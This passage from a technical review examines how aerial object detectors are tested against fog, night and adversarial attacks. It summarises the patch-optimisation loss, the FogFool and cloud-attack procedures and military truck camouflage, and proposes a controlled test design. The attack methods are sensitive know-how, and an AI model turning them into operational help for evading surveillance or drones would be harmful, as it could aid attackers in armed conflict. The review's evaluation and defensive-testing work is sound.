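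The two-step training accounts for much of the improvement on real haze. Feng and colleagues first trained each detector on synthetic haze, then on the 400 real images at a lower learning rate with the early layers frozen. The VFNet detector scored 35.6% on real haze with this method and 25.6% without it. It scored 49.5% on synthetic haze in both cases, so a test on synthetic haze alone would have missed the gain. Training only on the 400 real images worked poorly because the detectors overfitted to such a small set.

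Feng and colleagues also built DeCoDet, a detector that estimates depth and adjusts its filters to it. They report an mAP of 38.7% on real haze in one table and 38.0% in another, compared with 37.2% for the best rival. This lead of about one point could be due to chance, because the real test set contains only 142 trucks and 179 buses, and these two classes have two thirds of the weight in the mAP.

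Restoration has shown a clearer benefit for night images. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) ran the same YOLOv11m detector on real night drone images before and after brightening them with an enhancement network. AP50 averaged over eight kinds of damage rose from 12.3% to 25.2%, and all eight improved. AP50 for spalling, where concrete has flaked away, rose from 7.9% to 24.0%. The detector would still miss or misplace much of the damage, so an inspector could not rely on it alone.

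Enhancement networks need to train on pairs of dark and well-lit images of the same scene, which are hard to obtain from the air because viewpoint and traffic change between flights. *AeroLLE* (2026) uses an image model to generate a well-lit version of each real night image, then screens the results. An enhancer trained this way may learn to add plausible details that were never in the scene. Testers should therefore judge it by detection scores on real night images and count false alarms separately.

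### What training for fog costs in clear air

Training on foggy images could make a detector worse on clear days, which make up most of its use. HazyDet cannot show whether this happens with overhead detectors because all its test images are hazy. The most detailed measurements come from Levy Birkental and colleagues, who used a ground camera to detect drones in the sky. This evidence is indirect because a small drone against a plain sky may disappear in fog sooner than a car on a road.

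They trained one YOLOv5m model on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, then tested both at ten levels of synthetic fog. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as the mean of three training runs.

| Fog (β) | Trained on clear images (%) | Trained on clear and foggy images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.05 | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.07 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
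| 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| 0.11 | 4.7 | 31.4 |
| 0.14 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

Training with fog lowered the score in clear air by 5.2 points, or 9.1% of the original, and raised it by up to 32 points in fog. For the model trained on clear images, about 70% of the total decline had occurred by the third fog level (β = 0.07), where recall had fallen from 91.9% to 38.2%. Testing only in clear air and thick fog would not show how early the failure begins. The remaining boxes were well placed, with a mean IoU of about 0.75 at every level, so the main problem was missed drones and low confidence.

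The software uses each pixel's position to calculate a stand-in for distance, so the fog levels do not correspond to visibility in metres. This method puts the thickest fog in the centre of the image, where most of the drones are. With uniform fog, the model trained on clear images scored 49.2% at the lightest level and 11.4% at the heaviest. Scores drop early and steeply with both kinds of fog, but the exact scores depend on how the fog was drawn.

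Arsenos and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images in their air-to-air tests. After they trained their eight detectors further on images with synthetic weather, noise and defocus, AP on clean images changed by between −2.9 and +1.0 points. On 10,641 images from real flights with cloud, light rain and varied light, AP rose for all eight, by 0.8 to 11.3 points. These flights also had different cameras and surroundings, so not all of the gain comes from better handling of weather.

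The strength of the fog may explain why the performance losses differ. Arsenos and colleagues designed their corruptions to keep the target visible at every level, and YOLOv5 scored slightly higher in their fog (66.0%) than on clean images (64.6%). Levy Birkental and colleagues used fog that is sometimes so thick that the drone is barely visible. Training a detector on such images could lead it to draw boxes on weak evidence, which would explain why its precision on clear images fell from 97.1% to 94.6%. A team could test this by leaving out training images in which a person cannot find the target.

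Whether fog training is worthwhile depends on how often fog occurs. If a share p of flying time is foggy, fog training raises the average score when p × (gain in fog) is greater than (1 − p) × (loss in clear conditions). With the figures above, the break-even share is 30% for the lightest fog, where the gain is 12.3 points, and 14% at β = 0.09, where it is 32 points. An operator who flies in fog 5% of the time would therefore get a better average from the model trained on clear images. If someone on the ground can wait for fog before moving, the score in fog matters instead of the average, and at β = 0.09 that score is 8.8% without fog training and 40.8% with it.

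## Testing adversarial patches across conditions

An attacker can put a patch on a roof and then wait for haze, so a test has to cover the patch alone, the condition alone, and both together. Many published tests leave out the combination. In their review *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, Chen and Chu (2024) note that light and cloud affect physical attacks and are hard to describe fully in an experiment, and that digital tests tend to leave out the weather.

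### What the optimisation tries to achieve

Most patches against overhead detectors come from the same kind of calculation. A computer pastes a pattern P into many images, runs the detector, and changes the pattern's colours little by little to make this quantity smaller:

L(P) = E_t[max S(x, t(P))] + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Here x is an image and t is a random change to the pattern's size, rotation and brightness. S is the set of objectness scores the detector gives across the image. E_t is the average over the random changes, and δ and γ weight the two penalties. The detector does not change.

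- **max S** is the highest objectness score in the image. If it falls below the detector's threshold, no car in the image gets a box.
- **NPS**, the non-printability score, adds up how far each colour in the pattern is from the nearest colour that a printer can reproduce.
- **TV**, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises jagged patterns, whose fine detail a camera would blur.

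*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) replaces the highest score with the mean score of all detected objects, so every object influences each step.

The random changes determine which conditions the patch can cope with. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) design printed clothing that hides people from drones. In simulation, their pattern hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 93% of cases when they had optimised it over several sizes, and in 59% when they had not. The penalties also affect how well a patch works. When Woo and Lee changed only the weight on smoothness, the average cut in objectness ranged from 33% to 81%. A badly made patch can therefore make a detector look robust, so before crediting the detector, a tester should confirm that the patch has worked at least once in the digital images it was made for.

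### Measures of a patch's strength

Three measures come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from the one that built UAVDT. Here, s is a car's objectness score without the patch, and s′ is its score with the patch.

| Measure | Definition | A stronger attack gives |
|---|---|---|
| Average objectness reduction rate (AORR) | mean of (s − s′) / s over all cars in the test images | a higher value |
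| Objectness score ratio (OSR) | mean s′ over frames with the patch, divided by mean s over frames without it | a lower value |
| Normalised detection rate (NDR) | share of frames with s′ ≥ τ, divided by share of frames with s ≥ τ, for a threshold τ | a lower value |

AORR suits digital tests, where the detector can process the same image with and without the patch. Outdoors, no two frames match exactly, so OSR and NDR compare averages from separate videos.

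Only NDR depends on the detection threshold. Suppose a car scores 0.90 in every frame without a patch. With the patch, it scores 0.60 in half the frames and 0.30 in the other half. OSR is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector still finds the car in every frame, so NDR is 1. At 0.50, NDR is 0.5, and at 0.70 it is 0. The same OSR can therefore occur when the detector finds the car in every frame or in none, depending on the threshold.

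Many other papers report an attack success rate, the share of objects or frames in which the detector misses the target. This figure needs a baseline, because if a detector misses a person in ordinary clothes in 30% of frames, those clothes would have an attack success rate of 30%.

An attack's success rate also depends on how a miss is defined. Yan and colleagues tested an earlier clothing pattern, AdvTexture, against Faster R-CNN. Its success rate was 8% when a detection required an IoU of only 0.01, and 62% when it required 0.5. In most cases the detector still drew a box on the person, so a rescue team would have found them even though the box was poorly placed.

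### Cars seen from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues ran one of the first physical tests from above. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on Cars Overhead With Context (COWC), a dataset of aerial car images, where it reached an AP50 of 0.50. They then attacked it, with full knowledge of the model, on a side street photographed from the tenth floor of a building, at a height of 40 m, and in a car park filmed from a drone at 60 m.

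The experiments used two patch placements. The on-car patch was a 1.19 × 0.84 m print on the roof. The around-car patch was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, enclosing the car on three sides. A driver could park inside the strips without altering the car. In the car park, the vehicles stood too close together for the strips, so the tests there used only the on-car patch.

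In the digital test, they pasted the patches into photographs of the same two scenes. They also pasted in patches of random colours as a control. The table gives AORR.

| Scene and placement | Optimised, as photographed | Random, as photographed | Optimised, with synthetic weather | Random, with synthetic weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on car | 0.712 | 0.290 | 0.615 | 0.303 |
| Side street, around car | 0.814 | 0.220 | 0.706 | 0.291 |
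| Car park, on car | 0.878 | 0.513 | 0.768 | 0.294 |

The around-car patch was the stronger of the two on the side street. The controls show that part of the effect does not come from optimisation. In the car park, a random pattern on the roof halved the scores because it covered features that the detector uses.

For the physical test, the team printed the optimised patches, put them on or around three cars, and filmed 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without. The table gives the mean OSR.

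| Scene, placement and light | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on car, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Side street, on car, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Side street, on car, moving through both | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Side street, around car, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, on car, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, on car, parked in shade | – | – | 0.208 |

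The two placements ranked in the opposite order from the digital tests. On the side street, on-car patches left 20 to 34% of the score, while around-car patches left 43% and 75%, so a tester who had relied on the digital ranking would have prepared for the weaker attack. Woo and Lee suggest this happened because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground depend on exact position, scale and surroundings.

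The empty cells make it impossible to isolate the effect of light in the car park. The patch worked best on the only car in the shade, but that car was also the only blue one, and its scores were visibly lower even without a patch. The side street allows a fairer comparison because the same two cars stood in both sun and shade. The patch worked equally well in sun and shade on the grey car, but better in shade on the white one. Two cars are too few to generalise from, even with many frames of each.

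The effect of altitude can't be isolated either. With a patch on the white car, 28.5% of the score remained from 40 m and 74.6% from 60 m, but the camera and background also differed, as did the patch, because the team optimised a separate pattern for each place.

The physical test included no random patch, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern, but the digital controls give a rough idea. In the car park, a random patch left about 49% of the score on average, and the grey and white cars tested there kept 51% and 75% with the optimised patch, so covering the roof could account for both results. On the side street, random roof patches left about 71%, far more than the 20 to 34% that remained in the physical test, so the pattern very probably contributed.

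### Patches in synthetic weather

Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of this work with newly optimised patches and added a third placement that put strips on only two sides of the car. Their results on the side street were close to the originals, with an AORR of 72.6% for patches on the car and 85.5% for patches around it.

They also present physical results, but these come from the experiment by Du and colleagues. The caption of their results table cites that team, the OSR values are the same, and the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames match the team's frame counts with and without patches. Together, the two papers provide one physical test, on three cars.

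Woo and Lee optimised each kind of patch with and without synthetic weather, then tested both versions on ordinary images and on images with weather. For each weather image, the software picked one of seven options at random: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. It altered the whole image after pasting in the patch, so the weather affected the patch as well as the scene.

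| Placement | Weather in the optimisation | AORR, ordinary (%) | AORR, weather (%) | mAP, ordinary (%) | mAP, weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On car | no | 72.6 | 64.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| On car | yes | 53.8 | 54.4 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Around car | no | 85.5 | 78.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Around car | yes | 79.4 | 71.8 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Two sides | no | 67.4 | 62.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| Two sides | yes | 66.5 | 59.4 | 5.5 | 12.3 |

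Woo and Lee conclude that adding weather to the optimisation does not strengthen a patch. The patches made without weather were stronger in all six comparisons when measured by AORR, but weaker in all six when measured by mAP, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

**Why the two measures disagree.** AORR depends on how far the scores of real cars fall. AP depends on whether those cars still rank above the false alarms, and on whether their boxes are in the right place. Suppose a detector gives each of four cars a score of 0.9:

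- Patch A lowers all four cars to 0.3, and no false alarm scores above 0.2. AORR is 67%, but every car still ranks above every false box, so AP stays at 1.
- Patch B lowers the cars only to 0.5 but adds 12 false boxes that score 0.6. AORR is 44%, but precision never rises above 4/16, so AP falls to 0.25.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pasted a patch into drone images of a military vehicle. The mAP of their Faster R-CNN fell from 0.71 to 0.14, while average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still found the vehicle but also drew many false boxes. These would slow down an analyst who checks every box and make an automatic count badly wrong.

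It is still unclear whether including weather effects in the optimisation helps an attacker. In the earlier experiment by Du and colleagues, it did not help as measured by either AP or AORR. Each optimisation also starts from random colours, so two runs of the same recipe can produce patches of different strength. A tester comparing recipes should make several patches with each.

The figures for the on-car patch made without weather show the effects of weather and the patch, separately and together. Each percentage in the table is a share of the no-patch score in the same column.

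| On the car roof | mAP, ordinary images | mAP, weather |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56.22 | 34.15 |
| Random patch | 20.01 (35.6%) | 16.48 (48.3%) |
| Optimised patch | 5.98 (10.6%) | 7.07 (20.7%) |

Weather alone cuts mAP from 56.22 to 34.15, or 61% of its original value, and the patch alone cuts it to 10.6%. If each removed the same share regardless of the other, the two together would leave 56.22 × 0.61 × 0.106, or about 3.6. The measured score is 7.07, nearly twice as high, so the patch removes a smaller share of mAP in bad weather. This is probably because haze and blur reduce the contrast of the pattern as well as that of the car.

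This should not reassure the operator much, because a detector with an mAP of 6 or 7 is close to useless. Waiting for bad weather would help only an attacker without such a patch. The result is also an average over seven kinds of weather, so it could look the same if the patch worked fully in darkness and failed in fog. If Woo and Lee used the original 63 test images of the side street, there are only about nine images for each kind of weather.

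Woo and Lee write that the optimised pattern, rather than simple covering or placement, causes most of the drop. This is right for the on-car patch when measured by AORR, since the random patch produces 40% of the effect. It is wrong when measured by mAP, because in ordinary images the optimised patch lowers mAP by 50.2 points and the random patch lowers it by 36.2, or 72% as much.

### The limits of scale

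A patch can only work if the camera resolves it. The table shows how many pixels Du and colleagues' printed patches would cover at different ground sample distances.

| GSD | On-car patch (1.19 × 0.84 m) | Width of a ground strip (20 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 40 × 28 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 15 cm | 8 × 6 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 30 cm | 4 × 3 pixels | less than 1 pixel |

At 30 cm, the resolution of the sharpest commercial satellites, the patch covers only about 12 pixels. Each pixel records the average colour of a 30 cm square, so the optimised detail is lost. To cover 40 × 28 pixels at that resolution, a patch would have to measure about 12 by 8 m, far larger than a car. Du and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but they filmed from 40 and 60 m. Patches on cars have not been tested at satellite resolution, and these pixel counts suggest they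 are unlikely to work there. Ships, aircraft and buildings have room for larger patterns.

The strongest reason to doubt that adversarial patches work comes from Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They drove a Jeep around a desert property in California with 1.2 m square patches on its roof, laid other patches along its route, and filmed 22 video sequences from a drone, mostly at 400 ft (122 m). They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage, three of them further trained on overhead images, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

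The same patches had worked digitally. Against the version trained on COWC, for example, the larger patch lowered mAP from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.27. The printed patches also caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, so the prints were not simply faulty. Patches on the Jeep caused no false detections, even in a phone photograph taken from the ground.

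Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main cause. They had optimised some of the patches on xView, a set of satellite images with a GSD of 30 cm. A patch 160 pixels wide in such an image represents an object 48 m across, but they printed it at about a fortieth of that size. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack.

The failure of the RAND patches is good evidence that a patch made for the wrong scale does not work, but weaker evidence that patches cannot work from above. RAND made all but one of its patches without random changes of size, and adding those changes did not make the attack work. Du and colleagues pasted their patch at roughly its true size into photographs of the place they would attack. The attacks also differed in aim, because the RAND patches mainly produce false boxes and the others suppress real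 ones. An attacker who knows the site, the model and the camera's height has a large advantage over one who does not. A tester can measure that advantage by making a patch for one altitude and flying at several others.

### Patterns beside and around aircraft

Lian and colleagues used a method called AP-PA to hide aircraft from ten detectors. The method places a patch on or just beside each aircraft and scales the patch to the aircraft's size. The table shows the average precision (AP) of five of the detectors, each attacked with a patch made for it. AP is measured relative to the detections on clean images, which count as 100%.

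| Detector | Random patch on aircraft (%) | Optimised patch on aircraft (%) | Optimised patch beside aircraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

The paper's headline result is a drop in AP of up to 87.86%, which is the difference between the random and the optimised patch for YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO version tested. For YOLOv5x, the same difference is 22.7 points. Patches on the aircraft did the most damage to YOLOv2 and SSD, while patches beside it did more to YOLOv5x and Swin Transformer. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the placement that was most effective against an older detector is also the worst case for a newer one.

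Lian and colleagues did not test random patches beside the aircraft as a control, because patches there do not cover the target. Woo and Lee's results on cars suggest that they needed this control. Random strips around the car lowered mAP from 56.2 to 27.3, so an unusual object next to a target can disturb detection even when its pattern has not been optimised.

Patches transferred unevenly between models. Under a patch made against YOLOv5s, YOLOv2 had an AP of 9.3%, while Swin Transformer had 83.8%, not far below its 89.1% under random noise. Testing a detector only with patches made against other models can therefore miss a weakness that a patch made against that detector would expose.

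*CBA* (2023), a paper on contextual background attacks, and *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (2023) both use the target's surroundings to attack the detector. *CBA* criticises earlier attacks on aerial detectors for having to cover the target, but both teams above had already placed patterns beside it. In the second paper, the pattern fills the area around a model aircraft and leaves the aircraft uncovered. The table shows average confidence over 18 model aircraft.

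| Detector | No pattern | Background made for this detector | Background made for YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.904 | 0.000 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

These are the strongest physical results against overhead detectors in this group, and they transfer well between detectors. Against Faster R-CNN, the background made for YOLOv5 worked better than the one made for Faster R-CNN. But the experiment did not include a random background as a control. Detectors learn aircraft against tarmac and grass, so any dense coloured pattern might lower their confidence. The aircraft were also scale models. A full-size version would need a printed surface larger than the aircraft, which would be expensive and obvious to a person viewing the image.

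Lian and colleagues also photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances. They show example pictures without detection rates for each angle, so readers can see that the patch sometimes works but not at which angles or distances it stops working.

### Tests over angle, distance and weather in 2025 and 2026

A flat patch on a roof disappears from view as the camera moves towards the side. Adversarial camouflage covers the whole surface of a vehicle or a person so that it works from more directions. Much of this research concerns driverless cars, so its results apply only partly to overhead detectors.

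*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of conditions that testers of overhead detectors could copy. In a driving simulator, the researchers varied the camera's elevation from 0° to 60° and its distance from 5 to 15 m, and used five weather settings. They also photographed 1:24 scale model cars. They report that their attack success exceeded that of earlier methods by an average of 13.5% across distances and 11.0% across angles.

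The angles overlap with those of an oblique drone view, but the distances do not. With a camera that gives a GSD of 3 cm at 100 m, a car is about 150 pixels long from that distance and 1,000 pixels long from 15 m. A pattern that works at 15 m may lose most of its detail at ordinary drone heights.

How much an attack's success varies with the view matters more than its average success. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that optimising the average over conditions, as the formula above does, leaves combinations of angle, distance and light in which the camouflage fails. Their method searches for those combinations and optimises the camouflage for them. Compared with the best rival method, it lowered average AP50 by a further 6.6% in digital tests and 6.1% in physical tests.

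A defender can exploit the views in which camouflage fails if the camera sees the target more than once. Suppose a pattern hides a car in 90% of views. A satellite that takes one picture will probably miss the car. A drone that circles and takes 20 independent views has only a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of missing it in all of them. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the real probability is higher. A test with video should therefore report the share of passes in which the detector found the target at least once, as well as the share of frames. It should also count the false alarms that occur when a single detection is enough to count as finding a target.

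*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that its vehicle camouflage loses effect more gradually in side views than earlier methods do. The reported success rates are averages over several detectors, which can also hide weak detectors. An operator uses one detector and needs the attack's success rate against it at each angle.

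Yan and colleagues used a drone to film a person in a printed long-sleeved shirt and trousers while the pose, viewpoint and distance changed continuously. They report one success rate for the whole sequence for each detector and confidence threshold, so readers can't tell whether the clothing failed from overhead or at close range. They describe no flight with the same person in plain clothes. Their simulated views also stay within 18° of horizontal, where a camera sees the chest and legs. From straight above, it would see mainly the head and shoulders, and much less of the shirt.

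### A minimal test design

The gaps in these studies suggest a design that is small enough for a single team to carry out. It uses three versions of each target in every condition:

1. **No patch.** This gives the natural loss from altitude, angle, light or weather.
2. **Random patch.** It has the same size, material and position as the optimised one. The difference from the unpatched target measures the effect of covering or crowding it.
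3. **Optimised patch.** The difference from the random patch measures what the optimisation adds.

A random patch is a fairer control if its colours and blotch sizes are similar to those of the optimised patch. Fine coloured noise blurs into a uniform grey from high up, while an optimised pattern often has large blotches that remain visible. One way to make a matching control is to cut a copy of the optimised pattern into large blocks and shuffle them. Several different controls are better than one, in case a particular arrangement happens to disturb the detector.

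The table shows invented recall figures for a test in clear air and haze.

| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Random patch | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Optimised patch | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Effect of covering the car | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Effect of the pattern | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The pattern lowers recall less in haze (by 0.15) than in clear air (by 0.40), so the effects of the haze and the pattern partly overlap. Recall is still lowest with the optimised patch in haze, and an attacker who could choose the conditions would use both. The report should give both findings, because the overlap explains how the patch works and the lowest recall shows what the detector can withstand.

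A few rules protect the comparison:

- Put each patch on every car in turn. This prevents the problem with the blue car, whose colour and light always occurred together.
- Change the order of the three versions between flights, so that the optimised patch does not always meet the lowest sun.
- Fix the confidence threshold beforehand, at the value used in service, and report recall and precision there.
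- State the size of the patch in pixels, after any resizing, for every condition.
- Include at least one patch optimised for the difficult condition. If a patch made on clear images fails in fog, fog may still favour an attacker who prepares for it.

The number of separate targets limits how small an effect the test can detect. With recall near 0.5, about 190 independent cars per cell give a 95% interval of ±0.10 on the difference between two versions, and about ±0.14 on the change in that difference between two conditions. Digital tests can easily include that many cars, which makes them a sensible way to search a large grid. Most teams testing outdoors will have only a handful. Using the same cars for all three versions removes some of the variation, but the interval should still be based on the number of cars and flights, not frames.

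If only a few flights are available, the tester should use them for three conditions: the most common one in service, the one with the lowest recall in digital tests, and one at an altitude the patch was not made for. The outdoor test should include patches both on the target and around it, even if one placement seemed harmless in digital tests.

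## Weather, shadow, viewpoint and paint used as the attack

An attacker can wait for fog, park in the shade or repaint a truck with only a rough idea of when detectors fail, whereas optimising a patch requires the target's detector or a good substitute for it.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let C be the set of conditions in which a detector works, q(c) the share of time that each condition lasts, and ℓ(c) the loss in that condition, here the share of objects missed. The average loss is

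R_avg = Σ_c q(c) ℓ(c)

and the worst-case loss is

R_max = max ℓ(c) over all c in C

The second formula does not include the frequencies q(c), so for an attacker who can wait, a condition that occurs twice a year matters as much as one that occurs every day.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% overall and 30% in fog, and fog occurs on 5% of mornings. Recall on the other mornings is then 82.6%. On average, the detector finds eight of ten trucks that move on random mornings, but three of ten if they move only in fog. If a truck passes under three drones and their results are independent, all three miss it 0.5% of the time on a clear morning and 34% of the time in fog.

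Most attackers have a deadline, so their situation falls between the average and the worst case. The next table is for a driver who leaves on the first foggy morning, or on the last possible morning if no fog comes.

| Mornings available | Chance of fog on at least one | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.71 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.41 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.30 |

The table treats mornings as independent. Real fog comes in spells, which lowers the chance of catching it during a short wait.

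The two measures can also rank improvements differently. If the operator raises recall in fog from 0.30 to 0.60, average recall rises by only 1.5 points, which a buyer might dismiss as noise. Recall against an attacker who can wait could rise by 30 points, but the gain will be smaller if another condition is now the worst. If recall at night is 0.45, for example, the attacker would switch from fog to darkness and the gain would be 15 points.

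None of this requires access to the model. Different detectors tend to fail in the same conditions. For example, the two that Chen and colleagues tested on ATR-UMOD both failed in fog and at night. An attacker can therefore learn a lot about when a detector is likely to fail by flying a cheap drone over their own truck and running a public YOLO model on the video.

### Searching for the worst fog or cloud

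Some researchers let the attacker choose the shape of the fog or cloud and compute a separate one for every image, although a real driver can only wait for fog. If x is an image, v a possible variation of the weather and ℓ(x, v) the resulting loss, they measure the average over x of max_v ℓ(x, v). This is at least as high as the average loss from the single worst v applied to all images, and it can be far higher.

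Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, attack classifiers that name the scene in an overhead image, such as a harbour or a car park. Their method, FogFool, has four steps:

1. Draw a fog mask with Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique for natural-looking random textures. Six layers, from coarse to fine, produce fog patches of different sizes.
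2. Blend the mask with white and then with the image, so that each pixel is 60% fog and 40% ground.
3. Use the model's gradients to find whether a brighter or darker mask at each point would increase the error, and change the mask there by one grey level.
4. Smooth the mask slightly, then repeat from step 2, for 20 rounds in total.

Random fog did much less harm than optimised fog. At this density and without step 3, most of the eight classifiers kept over 90% of their clean accuracy. With step 3, the fog made the models misclassify 96.8% of the images they had classified correctly in one dataset, and 99.96% in the other.

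FogFool's search changes each pixel of the final image by less than 10 grey levels out of 255. It takes 20 steps of one level each, which can move the mask by at most 20 levels, and blending keeps 48% of that change. FogFool is therefore close to an ordinary digital attack on an image that is already foggy.

All the tests were digital, and a physical version is hard to imagine. At 30 cm per pixel, a breeze of 3 m/s moves real fog ten pixels per second, so nobody could hold the pattern in place. An attacker who can edit the image file does not need fog, because PGD, a standard digital attack, succeeded on 99.8% of images in the first dataset.

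Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, add synthetic clouds to images to attack classifiers, using only the classifiers' outputs. In their method, 58 numbers set each cloud's shape, mix of coarse and fine detail, and thickness. The software starts with 100 random clouds, measures the probability the classifier gives the right answer under each, and combines clouds to make more harmful ones. With at most 3,000 queries, the attack made the classifiers mislabel 90.7% of images in one dataset and 94.7% in the other.

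Successful attacks took an average of 207 queries on the first dataset and 149 on the second. The search tried 100 clouds per round, so it had few rounds in which to refine them. Much of its success therefore probably comes from trying many clouds. A type of cloud that fools a model 1% of the time looks harmless on average, but 100 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

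People on the ground cannot make those attempts, because they neither choose the cloud nor see the classifier's output. They know only that it is cloudy, so their gain from waiting depends on average recall under clouds of that thickness. Neither the 90.7% nor the 94.7% is a suitable estimate of that gain.

Both studies attack classifiers, which give one answer per image. An attack on a detector has to suppress the detection of each vehicle, so the success rates do not apply to detectors. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier attack on aerial detectors by Tang and colleagues, who simulated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares. The simulated weather had the right colours but formed rings and triangles. Failure on a white triangle shows a weakness in the detector, but it is poor evidence of how the detector would perform in snow.

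*AdvCloud*, the attack in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2023), targets models that mark the pixels of the most prominent object in an image. It adjusts exposure and adds noise, while a second network makes the result look more like ordinary cloudy images. According to Ma and colleagues, the images still contain unnatural noise, and the cloud covers the whole scene.

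### Shadows and viewpoints

Shadows are easier to control than fog because a person can cast one with a board. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) optimises shadows on traffic signs without access to the model's internals. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of one test set and 90.5% of another. In a physical test with a moving camera, it misled the model more than 95% of the time.

This is good evidence that a shadow attack can work in the physical world, but it covers only ground level. A traffic sign is flat and faces a nearby camera, while a car seen from a drone is small and has a curved roof. The sun's movement would also soon put a carefully placed shadow in the wrong position. With the sun at 45°, the shadow of a board 2 m above a car roof shifts by roughly half a metre an hour. Parking in the shade of a building is more practical. A test of shadow attacks from the air should include random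 shadows of the same area as a control.

ViewFool searches for the viewpoints from which a model fails. As *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes it, the method first builds a neural radiance field (NeRF), a 3D model learned from photographs that can render an object from new positions. It then looks for a distribution p of viewpoints v that makes this quantity large:

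E_{v∼p}[ℓ(v)] + λH(p)

The first term is the average loss over those viewpoints. H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a single camera position, which a moving drone would pass in an instant.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary test sets of unusual viewpoints cannot measure the worst case, because they contain only the views that someone happened to collect. It also criticises ViewFool for finding too narrow a range of bad viewpoints, and its own search covers several separate regions at once. The experiments use image classifiers, so they do not show how much an overhead detector's performance would drop.

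For an overhead detector, the search also has to reflect who controls what. Let a stand for the choices of the person on the ground, such as a truck's heading, its distance from a wall and its time of departure, and let d stand for everything else, including the camera's position. The relevant loss is

max_a E_d[ℓ(a, d)]

Searching every camera angle for the worst one would overstate the threat from an attacker who cannot move the camera. But satellite passes are predictable, so a driver can choose one that views the area from far from overhead. In the Atlanta tests, buildings were much harder to detect at such angles.

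### Striped trucks in Ukraine

*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, reports that pro-Russian bloggers began to describe Russian military trucks painted with vivid stripes in late May 2026. One blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. At the time, Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones to strike Russian supply vehicles.

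The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* describes white paint over dark green on two makes of heavy truck. Some trucks have roughly straight stripes and others leaf-like swirls, and the paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels. The name "dazzle" comes from the patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War.

*Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's report of 4 June 2026 for the broadcaster RFE/RL, quotes Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin. Humphreys says the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. This is deliberate covariate shift. He adds that no single pattern would work for long.

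The explanation is sound, but the reports give no measured detection rates for striped and plain trucks. They do not identify the detectors, their training images or the drones' flying heights. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) quotes a more cautious view, that unfamiliar patterns "may" reduce accuracy if the training data contain nothing similar.

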